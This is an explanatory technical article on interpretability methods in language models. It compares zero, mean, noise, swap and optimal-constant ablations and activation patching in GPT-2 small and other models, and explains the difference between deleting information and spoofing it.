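# Plausible but wrong versus missing internal states in neural networks

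## What an internal state is and how it can be replaced or removed

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations. The numbers that a component produces while processing an input are its activation, or internal state. Researchers can overwrite an activation while the network runs, mostly to find out what the component contributes, and an attacker with access to the running system could do the same. The network's response depends on the replacement numbers. One claim is that networks produce confident outputs from a state that is plausible but wrong, and handle a missing state better.

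GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The example comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which are small components that carry information from one word to another. A few of them, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. An experimenter can overwrite one name mover's output at that position with zeros, so that the head adds nothing to the calculation. The experimenter can instead run the model on "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Alice gave the apple to", save the head's output, and write it into the Mary and John run. The head then adds a well-formed signal for "Tom", a name that does not appear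 in the Mary and John sentence.

### How a transformer gets from words to probabilities

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. These vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in, so that the vector at each token position is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. For one token position and layer *l*:

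new stream = old stream + attention output of layer *l* + MLP output of layer *l*

The MLP is a small network that works on each token position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and each attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads that do this in parallel. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the name movers place an average of 0.59 of their weight on the name that should come next. Later tokens need the keys and values of earlier ones, so a model that generates text stores them in a KV cache. Anyone who can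 write to that cache can tamper with the model's later output.

Each layer also begins with a normalisation step, and another one follows the last layer. In its simplest form, it divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then applies a learned scaling. The division removes the vector's overall size but keeps its proportions, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13) before the scaling. This matters for experiments on internal states because if an experimenter removes one head's output and the total shrinks, the division scales up everything that is left.

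At the end, the model converts the last vector into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 between the logits of the right name and the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

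Two kinds of loss are common in this field. Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.49 gives a loss of 0.71. KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities and doesn't require a correct answer. If the intact model gives John 0.9 and Mary 0.1, and the altered model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. KL divergence is therefore better suited to measuring how much a replacement changes a model's predictions, whether or not they were right to begin with. Li and Janson, for instance, score the altered model against the intact model's predictions.

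Accuracy is a cruder measure than either. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences, but gives the right name a mean probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the model in a later run on the same task. A replacement can also lower a model's confidence substantially without changing its top answer. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) therefore ranked heads by log-probability on a word-copying task that GPT-2 small already solved 99.5% of the time.

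### The four common replacements

Ablation means overwriting a component's activation to see what the network does without it. The replacement value is called the baseline, and four baselines are common.

| Replacement | What the experimenter writes | Effect on the name mover in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The head adds nothing to the residual stream |
| Mean | The head's average output over many sentences | The head adds a blend of many names |
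| Noise | The original output plus random numbers | The head adds a blurred signal for "John" |
| Resample | The head's output on another sentence | The head adds a signal for another name, such as "Tom" |

The effect of replacing a state with its mean depends on which sentences are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the original but with three unrelated names. This removes whatever varies from sentence to sentence, such as which name the head outputs, and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name.

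Adding noise differs from the other three methods because it leaves part of the original value in place. Experimenters often add the noise to the vectors of the key input words rather than to an attention head deeper in the network. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's word vectors. A resampled value, also called a swap, does not depend on the current sentence, but a single one may be unrepresentative. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts in *The Hydra Effect*, which studied a 7-billion-parameter model.

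Where a value is overwritten matters as much as what replaces it. The outputs of attention heads are separate only until the output matrix mixes them. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, and so removed a bit of every head's output. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects this code measured on the copying task had almost no correlation (0.057) with the effects of zeroing heads before the mixing, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Current work tends to overwrite values in the right place. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) inserts its mean values immediately before the output matrix.

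### Activation patching step by step

Resampling is one use of a more general procedure, activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps, which are as follows for the names example.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect. Here the source is the sentence about Alice and Tom, and the destination is the one about Mary and John.
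2. Run the model on the source and save the activations.
3. Run the model on the destination. When the calculation reaches the chosen head, write the saved activation over the fresh one and let the run continue.
4. Compare the result with the two unaltered runs. The probabilities of "Tom" and "John" show how far the answer has moved.
5. Repeat for every other component of interest.

The saved activation replaces the fresh one rather than being added to it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) specifies that all other heads, all other token positions and all MLPs run without modification. Later components may still produce different outputs because their input has changed.

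The source prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as the destination prompt. Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language. If the source is instead an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, only the language changes.

Patching can run in either direction. Putting an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the correct output. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the correct output. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right name, the model still produces it when one head is corrupted, and restoring either head in a corrupted run recovers it. If producing the name requires both heads, corrupting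 one is enough to lose it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

When patching is used to repair a corrupted run, Zhang and Nanda report a score based on the logit difference between the two answers, where 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. A score of 0.5 can mean that the model has lost its preference between the answers, rather than half recovered the correct one. For example, this happens if the clean run favours John over Mary by 4, the corrupted run favours Mary over John by 4, and the patched run favours neither.

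### Missing, off-distribution and inconsistent values

Talk of "removing" a state runs together three properties that can occur separately.

For this claim, a value is missing when the original information about the input is gone and nothing definite has replaced it. Both conditions are necessary, because a swap also removes the head's signal for "John" but puts "Tom" in its place. Using the head's average output over many names comes closer to a missing value, since the average still indicates that a name is due but no longer which one.

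A value is off-distribution when the component does not produce it on ordinary inputs. Exact zero is off-distribution for many heads, and Huang points out that a head's contribution is never exactly zero during training. Combining parts of ordinary values can also produce an off-distribution value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a small proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, and its ordinary values fill a disc of radius *r*. Measured from the centre of the disc, one input gives the point (*r*, 0) and another gives (0, *r*), both on the edge. Taking the first number from the first point and the second number from the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge of the disc.

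A value is inconsistent when it does not fit the rest of the calculation on the present input. The head's output from the Alice and Tom sentence is ordinary, in that the model produces it whenever it processes that sentence, but it is inconsistent here because every other component is working on Mary and John. A swap need not be inconsistent. If the source sentence also calls for "John", the head's output is much the same as before. A value can also be off-distribution without being missing or contradicting the sentence. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply an internal feature by as much as 15. Doing this to the name mover's output would give a value far outside the normal range that still pointed to the right name.

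Zero does not automatically belong to any of these categories. It is a value like any other, just as zero degrees is a temperature. If a unit has the value 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones, the neutral point is their midpoint, 3. Setting the unit to zero moves it past 2, so later layers that respond to this difference get a stronger signal for "false" than any false statement gives them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) states the general rule that zero is neutral for such a pair only if the midpoint of the two values is zero.

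A unit's usual value is closer to zero in some models than in others, so replacing it with zero can have a different effect from replacing it with its mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost when the activations of the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical task are replaced with zeros and with means. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the average activations are close to zero, and the losses under the two replacements correlate almost perfectly (0.988 to 0.999). In GPT-2, the averages often differ clearly from zero, and the correlation is 0.541.

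### The claim as four premises

The claim that a plausible wrong state does more harm than a missing one rests on four premises.

1. Later layers receive numbers with no record of their origin. McGrath and colleagues describe an intervention as swapping the function that normally computes an activation for a constant, whatever the inputs to that function are. The next layer gets a vector in either case, and the vector has no label to show whether the model computed it or an experimenter wrote it.
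2. A borrowed value carries definite information about some input. The name mover's output from the other sentence stands for "Tom" and not for names in general. Li and Janson call the insertion of such false or conflicting information spoofing, and the mere loss of the original information deletion.
3. A removed value carries no such information. After the removal, nothing at that point in the calculation favours Tom, Mary or anyone else.
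4. A network hedges when a signal is absent. That is, it spreads its probability over several answers and does not settle on one.

Given all four, the two experiments on the name mover should end differently, at least if no other component makes up for the change. The model should confidently favour "Tom" when given the borrowed value, and divide its probability among the names it has seen when the value is removed. The cross-entropy loss is 4.6 for a model that gives the correct name, John, a probability of 0.01, and 0.69 for one that splits its probability evenly between John and Mary. The gap in accuracy would be narrower, since an even split still gives the wrong name about half the time.

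The premises can also fail separately. If the rest of the sentence's internal states contradict "Tom" strongly enough, later layers might give the borrowed value less weight, even though nothing marks it as borrowed. If an experimenter removes a signal by overwriting it with a number that later layers happen to treat as a signal for "Mary", the removal is in effect another swap.

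## Deletion and spoofing in ablation experiments

Ablation usually makes a network's predictions worse. Some of the harm comes from losing the original activation (deletion), and some can come from misleading content in the value that replaces it (spoofing). A single measurement of the damage combines both effects. Li and Janson defined each effect and devised a replacement value that minimizes spoofing.

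### How a replacement does harm

Li and Janson measure the harm from ablating a component as a loss gap, which is the model's average loss with the component ablated minus the intact model's average loss. The loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, so the intact model scores zero and the gap cannot be negative, even when an ablation makes the answers more accurate.

An ablation is total when the replacement value is statistically independent of the model's input. Replacing a value with zero or with its mean is a total ablation because the replacement is the same for every input. A random swap, which takes the value from a randomly chosen prompt, is also total. Adding noise is only a partial ablation because the original value plus noise still depends on the input. A matched swap is also partial. It takes the value from a prompt that closely resembles the current one,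 such as the same sentence with different names, so the replacement still contains information about the current sentence.

Every total ablation deletes all the information that the component carried about the present input. This does harm if later layers needed it. Spoofing adds to the harm in two ways. The replacement may carry false information, which makes the model treat an input *x* as if it were another input *x′*. Or it may carry information that conflicts with what the untouched components have computed from *x*. The model then processes a combination that no training input produced, and because training never shaped its response, later activations can become incoherent.

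Both can happen in the Mary and John sentence. A signal for "Tom" written into one name mover conflicts with the other heads. If we instead overwrite every activation with those from the Alice and Tom sentence, there is no conflict, and the model behaves as it does on that sentence, giving an answer that is wrong for the sentence it received.

Spoofing differs from being off-distribution. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Almost any replacement therefore produces a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself. Many of these combinations are harmless, since later layers may respond to the new value just as they did to the old one. A complete swap, however, still spoofs even though it is in-distribution in every respect.

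The paper illustrates the difference with a classifier that has two inputs, *x* and *x′*, and two labels, and whose answer depends entirely on one component. The intact classifier gives the labels probabilities of (1, 0) for *x* and (0, 1) for *x′*. If the component's information is removed and the classifier outputs (0.5, 0.5), the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The paper prints this loss as log 0.5, which has the wrong sign. If the experimenter instead replaces the component's activation on *x* with its activation on *x′*, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

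A slightly less confident classifier shows how the common baselines compare. Suppose that the component, like the unit for true and false statements in the previous section, has the value 4 on *x* and 2 on *x′*, that the two inputs are equally common, and that the intact classifier gives the right label a probability of 99%. Suppose also that the difference between its two logits changes linearly with the component's value. Replacing the value with the mean, 3, leaves the classifier undecided and gives a loss of 0.64 nats. A random swap picks the right value half the time and gives a loss of 4.5 nats the other half, for an average of 2.25. Setting the value to zero exaggerates the signal for *x′*. The loss is then very small when the input is *x′* and 13.6 nats when it is *x*, for an average of 6.8. All three replacements delete the same information, yet the largest average loss is more than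 ten times the smallest.

### Optimal ablation

The mean is the best constant in that example because the two inputs mirror each other. In a real network, later layers respond to a component in more complicated ways, and the mean can be a poor choice. Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage over a set of inputs. Write *M*(*x*) for the intact model's output on input *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) for its output when the component has the value *a*, and *L* for the loss. Then define

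*g*(*a*) = the average over inputs *X* of *L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*)).

The optimal constant *a\** is the value of *a* that makes *g*(*a*) smallest.

No other total ablation can have a smaller loss gap, and the proof is short.

1. A total ablation draws its replacement value *A* from some distribution, independently of the input. For zeros and means, that distribution contains a single value.
2. Because *A* is independent of the input, the average loss in the cases where *A* equals *a* is *g*(*a*). The average loss over all cases is therefore the average of *g*(*A*).
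3. No value of *g* is below *g*(*a\**), so their average cannot be below it either.

Step 2 of the argument holds only if the replacement value is independent of the input. Noise and matched swaps can perform better than the optimal constant because their values may still carry useful information about the input.

Li and Janson use this to measure spoofing. A random swap and the optimal constant both delete all the information the component carried about the input, without replacing any of it. If the swap does more damage, the difference must come from the value it inserted. The same holds for zeros and means, so any damage they do beyond that of the optimal constant is due to spoofing.

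The optimal gap may still include some spoofing, because a component that always conveys strong and exact information may have no neutral value, just as a signpost has no direction that means "unknown". The optimal gap is therefore an upper limit on the harm from deletion, provided the constant only replaces the lost signal. Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant may also activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task, although they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.

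There is also no formula for *a\**, so the search starts from the mean and improves it with gradient descent, using a separate constant for each token position. If the search stops short of the optimum, the share due to spoofing looks smaller than it is. The result is specific to the task, because the constant is the best one for the inputs used in the search.

### Replacing one component at a time

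Li and Janson applied each baseline to the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, one component at a time, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the matched swap, they replaced only the names in the sentence, using random ones that were all different.

| Replacement | Average loss gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
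| Random swap | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Matched swap | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, a random swap did between five and six times the damage of the optimal constant, and zeroing did about nine times the damage. This supports the claim that a wrong state is worse than a missing one if "missing" means the best available neutral value, but not if it means zero. By the reasoning above, spoofing accounted for about 89% of the harm from zeros, 82% of the harm from random swaps and 67% of the harm from means.

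The averages are closer than the medians, with zeros and random swaps nearly tied. Components with large effects contribute most to an average, so the order may well differ from one component to another. All the gaps are also small, since each experiment changed only one of the 156 components. KL divergence measures how far the predictions moved, but not whether the model became confident in a wrong name or merely unsure of the right one.

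The matched swap did about half as much damage as the random one. One reason is that the two sentences share most of their words, so there is little for the replacement to conflict with. Another is that a sentence with three different names has no correct continuation, so its activations do not strongly favor any particular name. But a matched swap also preserves useful information, and we cannot tell from the table how much of its advantage comes from that.

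### Replacing many units at once

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that swaps did more harm than zeros in most of their tests. They chose units (individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads) at random and replaced 10% more of them at each step until they had replaced them all. Their models were OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, which predict the next token, RoBERTa Large, which fills in masked words, and a vision transformer (ViT) that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Besides zeros and means, they tried each unit's most common value, which they call its peak. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers after they had replaced half of the units.

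| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 4.26 to 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 4.52 to 5.88 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 7.85 to 10.09 |
| ViT | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 3.22 |

Accuracy followed the same pattern. Mistral predicted 60% of tokens correctly when intact, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with swaps.

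These swaps differ from the ones in GPT-2 small, however. Pochinkov and colleagues recorded the replacement values while the language models read random characters, random tokens or text that OPT had generated, and while the ViT processed random pixels. Most of these inputs are unlike ordinary text or images, so the values may not count as plausible. But implausibility alone does not explain the damage, because values from generated text, the most natural of the three text sources, did the most damage in Mistral and RoBERTa, although they did the least in OPT.

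Setting units to zero was also a milder intervention in these models. Pochinkov and colleagues observe that most of the units have values centred on zero, so zeroing a unit is nearly the same as replacing its value with the mean. The study of grammatical agreement in the previous section found that average activations in GPT-2 are often some distance from zero.

The number of replaced units probably matters too. Li and Janson also tested GPT-2 small with 1,000 connections between components left intact and the rest replaced, searching for the best 1,000 separately for each baseline. With optimal constants, the loss was 32% lower than with matched swaps, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random swaps. Random swaps therefore did about three times as much damage as means, compared with 1.4 times when only one component changed. The test did not include zeros, so we cannot tell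 from it how zeros and swaps compare when most of the model changes.

Pochinkov and colleagues did not measure confidence directly, but their results give a hint about it. A model that spreads its probability evenly over *N* possible answers has a loss of ln *N*. A higher loss means that the model gives the right answers less probability than an even spread would, so it must be confidently wrong at least some of the time. Mistral chooses among 32,000 tokens, so its even-spread loss is 10.4. With 90% of the units replaced, its loss was above that level when the replacement values came from random characters (12.7) or generated text (10.8), but not when they were zeros (6.8) or means (6.9), as the claim predicts.

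The other models fit it less well. RoBERTa has about 50,000 tokens and an even-spread loss of 10.8. At 90%, every baseline exceeded that loss, including zeros at 13.0, so removing most of RoBERTa's attention signals did not make it spread probability evenly across tokens. Values recorded on random tokens gave the lowest loss, 11.3, although zeros kept more answers correct (11.2% against 7.6%). In the ViT, all the baselines ended between 7.0 and 7.1, close to the even-spread loss of 6.9, so the choice of baseline hardly affected the loss by then.

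### Noise compared with a change of name

Noise is hard to classify as either a missing value or a wrong one, because it leaves part of the original in place and adds meaningless content. Zhang and Nanda compared it with a clean substitution on 500 sentences in GPT-2 small. This time they altered the input and let the model process it normally. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", they changed only the second "Mary". They either added noise to its word vector or replaced it with "John", which makes an ordinary sentence whose correct continuation is "Mary".

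On the original sentences, the name mover heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Changing the name preserved this pattern but reversed the roles of the two names. Adding noise split the heads' attention between the names, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information, but they call the evidence tentative.

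A second test, on another group of heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, supports the same conclusion. Restoring these heads' original activations recovered the whole logit difference after a name change (a score of 1.04, where 1 is the intact model), but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so some of the disturbance from noise must have reached the output by other routes. Noise also made one early head appear to work against the right answer, although that head normally helps by detecting that a name occurs twice.

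The nearly even division of attention between Mary and John is also roughly what hedging between them would require. The output fits this reading too, because the originally correct name kept more probability after noise than after a clear substitution. Its probability averaged 0.13 after noise and 0.03 after the change of name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three name positions with unrelated names, it fell to 0.0005. It would be unfair to call the model mistaken after a change of name, though, because its answer was right for the sentence it received.

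Noise can also leave much of the original signal in place. Li and Janson compared it with a fitted constant in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They applied each to the vectors of the words that name the subject. The intact model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3% and the constant to 8.7%.

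The difference affected what the experiment could locate, because noise made the important layers look less important and the unimportant ones look more important. Restoring the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability for the best group after the constant, and at most 20.2% after noise. Groups in the middle of the network, which seem to play little part in the task, recovered an average of 1.7% after the constant and 7.0% after noise.

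### How circuit scores depend on the baseline

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. To test one, researchers typically ablate everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour remains. This test replaces most of the model, so a misleading baseline can make a good circuit look bad.

Li and Janson found signs of this in the hand-built circuit that Wang and colleagues described for the names task. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size that a computer search found had a 29% lower loss than the hand-built one. With the other baselines, the search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-built one and had losses 84% to 85% lower. Wang and colleagues chose their components after studying the model carefully, so they probably didn't miss most of the important ones. A better explanation is that the replaced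 components outside the circuit were feeding it misleading signals, and the search found combinations that happened to be less sensitive to them.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with different baselines. They measured the share of the logit difference between the two names that remained after ablation. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% using mean activations. Using activations from sentences with three unrelated names gave systematically lower scores than using means. The difference was statistically significant when they replaced the outputs of whole components, but not when they replaced individual connections.

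Other choices also changed the score. Replacing connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies raised the median well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. The scores also varied greatly between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A lower average under swaps is therefore only modest evidence that swaps mislead the circuit more than means do.

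The choice of baseline can change which parts belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a written program, so its workings are known exactly. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x. One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the connection's value from another input changes nothing, while setting it to zero erases the position information. The connection therefore counts as necessary only if the experimenter uses zeros.

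Conmy and colleagues, who introduced the automatic circuit-finding method ACDC in 2023, reported that replacing activations with zeros often worked better than swapping in activations from corrupted prompts. For the tiny transformers, their list of correct connections was the one that zeros require. Miller and colleagues found that search methods based on swaps failed to recover that list in full, but recovered the circuit perfectly when the list was the one that swaps require. At least in these models, then, swaps appeared weaker because they were scored against the connections that zeros require.

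Another suggested explanation is that some components hurt performance. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name, which Zhang and Nanda call negative name movers. Zeroing such a head stops it from lowering that score and can improve the model's answers. Swapping in another value also stops this, but the head may then lower the score of a different name. When an experimenter ablates many components together, these gains offset part of the harm, so one baseline can look better for reasons unrelated to how well the model handles missing information. Accuracy can rise when a harmful head is removed, whereas under KL divergence from the intact model, any change in the predictions counts as damage.

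### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, with four tasks and several models. It compares matched swaps, means and optimal constants as replacements in one fast search method, which estimates the effect of replacing each connection. The score measures how far the resulting circuits depart from the full model over a range of circuit sizes, and zero is best. On the names task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with matched swaps scored 0.03, against 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a newer model, the scores on that task were much closer, at 0.15 for matched swaps, 0.18 for means and 0.16 for optimal constants.

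However, the benchmark tests every circuit with matched swaps, and Mueller and colleagues note that this favours circuits found in the same way. They also fitted the optimal constants separately from the search to save computing time, whereas Li and Janson fit the two together. One model in the benchmark avoids the bias towards swaps because its designers trained it to use a known circuit. For that model, the score measures how well a method ranks the true connections above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and matched swaps 0.73. The large advantage of swaps in GPT-2 small therefore may not reflect a better account of how the model works. It also does not show which replacement harms a model least, since the benchmark compares the circuits that each replacement helps to find.

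Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared zero ablation with mean ablation in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the names task and multiple-choice questions. They ablated the circuits themselves and measured the fall in accuracy under each method. For circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs, the two falls had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuits.

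A high correlation shows that the two baselines rank ablations alike, but one could still do more damage throughout. Li and Subramani also report how much more accuracy a model loses from ablating the circuit than from ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. For heads and MLPs, this difference was 0.56 of the original accuracy with zeros and 0.59 with means under one search method, and 0.11 and 0.14 under the other. Subtracting the damage from a random set would hide any extra harm that zeros do everywhere. The similar results still indicate that conclusions about which components matter depend less on the choice between zeros and means in these models than the results from GPT-2 small would suggest. However, accuracy doesn't measure confidence, and the comparison did not include swaps.

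### Which baseline answers which question

The baselines disagree partly because they simulate different events. Zeroing a component's output is the same as removing the component from the model, since each component only adds its output to the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this to make models smaller. They also point out that setting the output to its mean is the same as replacing the component with a fixed addition to the stream, which keeps the component's usual contribution and requires almost no computation.

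The choice between zeros and means also determines how much of the task the experiment covers. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros for studying how GPT-2 small works out that a name should come next, because means taken over similar sentences preserve that information. They recommend means for studying how the model picks the right name once it is due to produce one.

| Question | Suitable baseline | Main limitation |
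|---|---|---|
| How well can the model do without the information in this component? | Optimal constant | Needs fitting for each task, and some components have no neutral value |
| What happens if someone removes this component from the model? | Zero | Later layers may respond to zero as a strong signal |
| Which components tell similar inputs apart? | Mean over those inputs | Keeps everything that the inputs have in common |
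| Which components carry the difference between two particular inputs? | Matched swap | The result depends on the choice of the pair |
| What does an ordinary value from an unrelated input do? | Random swap | Mixes deletion with spoofing |
| How well does the model cope with a degraded signal? | Noise | An unknown amount of the original remains |

To test whether a wrong state is worse than a missing one, an experimenter needs to ablate the same component with both a random swap and the optimal constant. Both delete the same information, so any difference in the result comes from what the swap inserts. The experimenter also needs to record the probability the model gives its preferred answer, because the difference in loss alone doesn't distinguish confident mistakes from uncertain ones.

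## Neutral signals, reversed signals and self-repair

A swap may do more harm than a deletion simply because it changes the activation more. Deleting a signal for "true" leaves no signal, while swapping in the activation from a false statement leaves a signal for "false". Ahmad and colleagues place both replacements on one scale, so it is possible to work out how much of the difference in harm comes from the size of the change. Their main subject is self-repair, in which a behaviour partly survives ablation because other components offset the loss. Self-repair could reduce the harm from deletions, swaps or both.

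### A scale for replacement values

The scale starts from two prompts that have opposite correct answers but otherwise match, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Write *a*(*x*) for a component's activation on the current prompt and *a*(*x′*) for its activation on the partner prompt. Let *m* be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = *a*(*x′*) − *a*(*x*) the contrast between them. Every value on the line through the two activations then has the form

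*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2)Δ.

The number λ is the dose. A dose of +1 gives the original activation and −1 gives the partner's, which is a matched swap. At 0 the component sits at the midpoint and no longer indicates which of the two prompts the model is reading. Doses below −1 exaggerate the partner's signal. Solving for λ gives the dose of any replacement value *v*:

λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

The unit from the earlier sections has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false one. On the true statement, where *m* is 3 and Δ is −2, replacing the value with zero gives a dose of −3, which is three times the usual signal for "false". On the false statement, Δ is +2 and the same replacement gives a dose of +3, which strengthens the correct signal. Ahmad and colleagues show that no fixed value can reverse the signal on both prompts if later units respond linearly. Those units get the same input from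 a fixed value on both prompts, so it can only erase the difference between the prompts or push both towards the same answer.

A mean over equal numbers of true and false statements is close to neutral on average, but not for every pair. The dose formula divides by the contrast, so a pair whose activations barely differ receives a large dose. The largest dose in the study had a magnitude of 5.1. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of two name mover heads gave median doses within 0.03 of zero, but doses fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of sentence pairs at one head and 8% at the other.

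The dose in a random swap depends on the donor. A donor with the same answer gives a dose near +1 and changes little, while a donor with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1. The average dose may be zero even though hardly any individual swap is neutral.

### Twice the change, twice the damage

The scale leads to a very simple account of why swaps do more harm. Let *M* be the model's margin, meaning the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and suppose that it changes linearly with the dose:

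*M*(λ) = *R* + *S*λ.

Here *S* is the component's signal and *R* is the support from the rest of the model, so the intact margin is *R* + *S*. A true deletion leaves *R*, which reduces the margin by *S*. A full swap leaves *R* − *S*, which reduces it by 2*S*. The later layers add up whatever they receive, so they don't have to treat plausible values differently for the swap to do more damage.

The linearity is an assumption. Ahmad and colleagues report a linear law for the contributions of individual units later in the network, but not for the margin of the whole model.

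For illustration, suppose that the component contributes 3 to the margin and the rest of the model contributes 2.

| Replacement | Dose | Margin | Probability of the right answer | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| Neutral value | 0 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.13 |
| Matched swap | −1 | −1 | 26.9% | 1.31 |

After deletion, the model still gives the right answer, though with less confidence. After the swap, it gives the wrong one. The swap reduces the margin by only twice as much as deletion does, but increases the loss by about ten times as much. More generally, deleting the component can't reverse the right answer if the rest of the model supports it, but a swap reverses it whenever the component supplies more than half of the margin.

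Whether a random swap looks more harmful than deletion depends on the measure. If half of the donors share the right answer, a random swap lowers the margin by an average of 3, the same as deletion, but its average loss is 0.66, five times the loss from deletion.

This account probably does not explain all of the damage Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small. For the median component, a random swap did five to six times as much damage as the optimal constant. Their loss gaps were small, and for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. A swap from a donor with the opposite signal would then do four times as much damage as deletion, and a swap from a matching donor would do none, so swaps would on average do twice as much damage as deletion. The rest of the gap must have another source, such as later layers that respond nonlinearly.

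### Swapping the core of a true-or-false judgement

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They made the false statements by replacing one fact with another of the same kind. For each model, they kept only the pairs of true and false statements it classified correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They then looked for units whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, reliably supported the right verdict on both true and false statements.

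The table gives the margin added up over the two statements of a pair, before and after the experimenters replaced the core's activations.

| Model | Core neurons | Original (+1) | Full swap (−1) | Exaggerated swap (−3) | Margin lost in the full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | −1.4 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | −2.3 | 53.9% |
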